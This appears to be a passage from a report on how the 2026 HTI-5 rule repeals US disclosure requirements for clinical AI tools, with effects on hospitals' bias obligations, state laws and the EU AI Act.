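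From January 2025, users of these tools had to have access to 31 facts about each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the requirement's later repeal. These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data its developers had trained it on, and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that companies had to disclose whether a tool used specific demographic data. They also had to describe what they had done to make its predictions fair. A tool didn't have to pass a fairness test, so disclosure helped only hospitals that read the information and knew how to judge it.

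A new rule, HTI-5, removes the 31 disclosures and a separate requirement that developers manage the risks of their tools. ONC finalized it on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the federal government's auditor, gives the effective date as 28 December, with a few parts following on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirement formally remains in force until 28 December.

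HTI-5 also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, many of them tied to old technology. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lower costs will give developers more time for their customers' needs and bring in more competitors, so that hospitals have more choice. Even with more choice, a hospital can't choose the fairer of two sepsis alerts if neither company publishes results by race and sex.

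The repeal also makes section 92.210 harder to comply with. A hospital must still try to identify tools that use race, sex or age, but vendors will no longer have to tell it which ones do. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic, a large health-record company, has promised to keep publishing this information voluntarily, while smaller developers have no obligation to. A large teaching hospital can demand the information in its contracts or test the tool on its own patients, but a small rural hospital may have neither the bargaining power nor the statisticians. If it asks a vendor and gets no answer, it may already have made the "reasonable efforts" that the law requires.

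### State law

States can go further than federal law. In 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth that the cost score's results were unlawful there even if unintentional, and their position didn't depend on Title VI. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, bars health insurers from using AI in ways that discriminate directly or indirectly when they review whether care is necessary. Schmidt's *State Law Alternatives for Medicaid Enforcement* examines how advocates for low-income patients can use state anti-discrimination laws to improve access to care. Because state laws differ, two patients with the same score from the same product may have different rights.

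### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places more of the responsibility on developers, before a hospital buys a tool. It classes software for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, along with the AI in many medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases, intended or not, that could lead to discrimination. They may use data on race to detect and correct such biases, under strict conditions. The duties for triage software were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.
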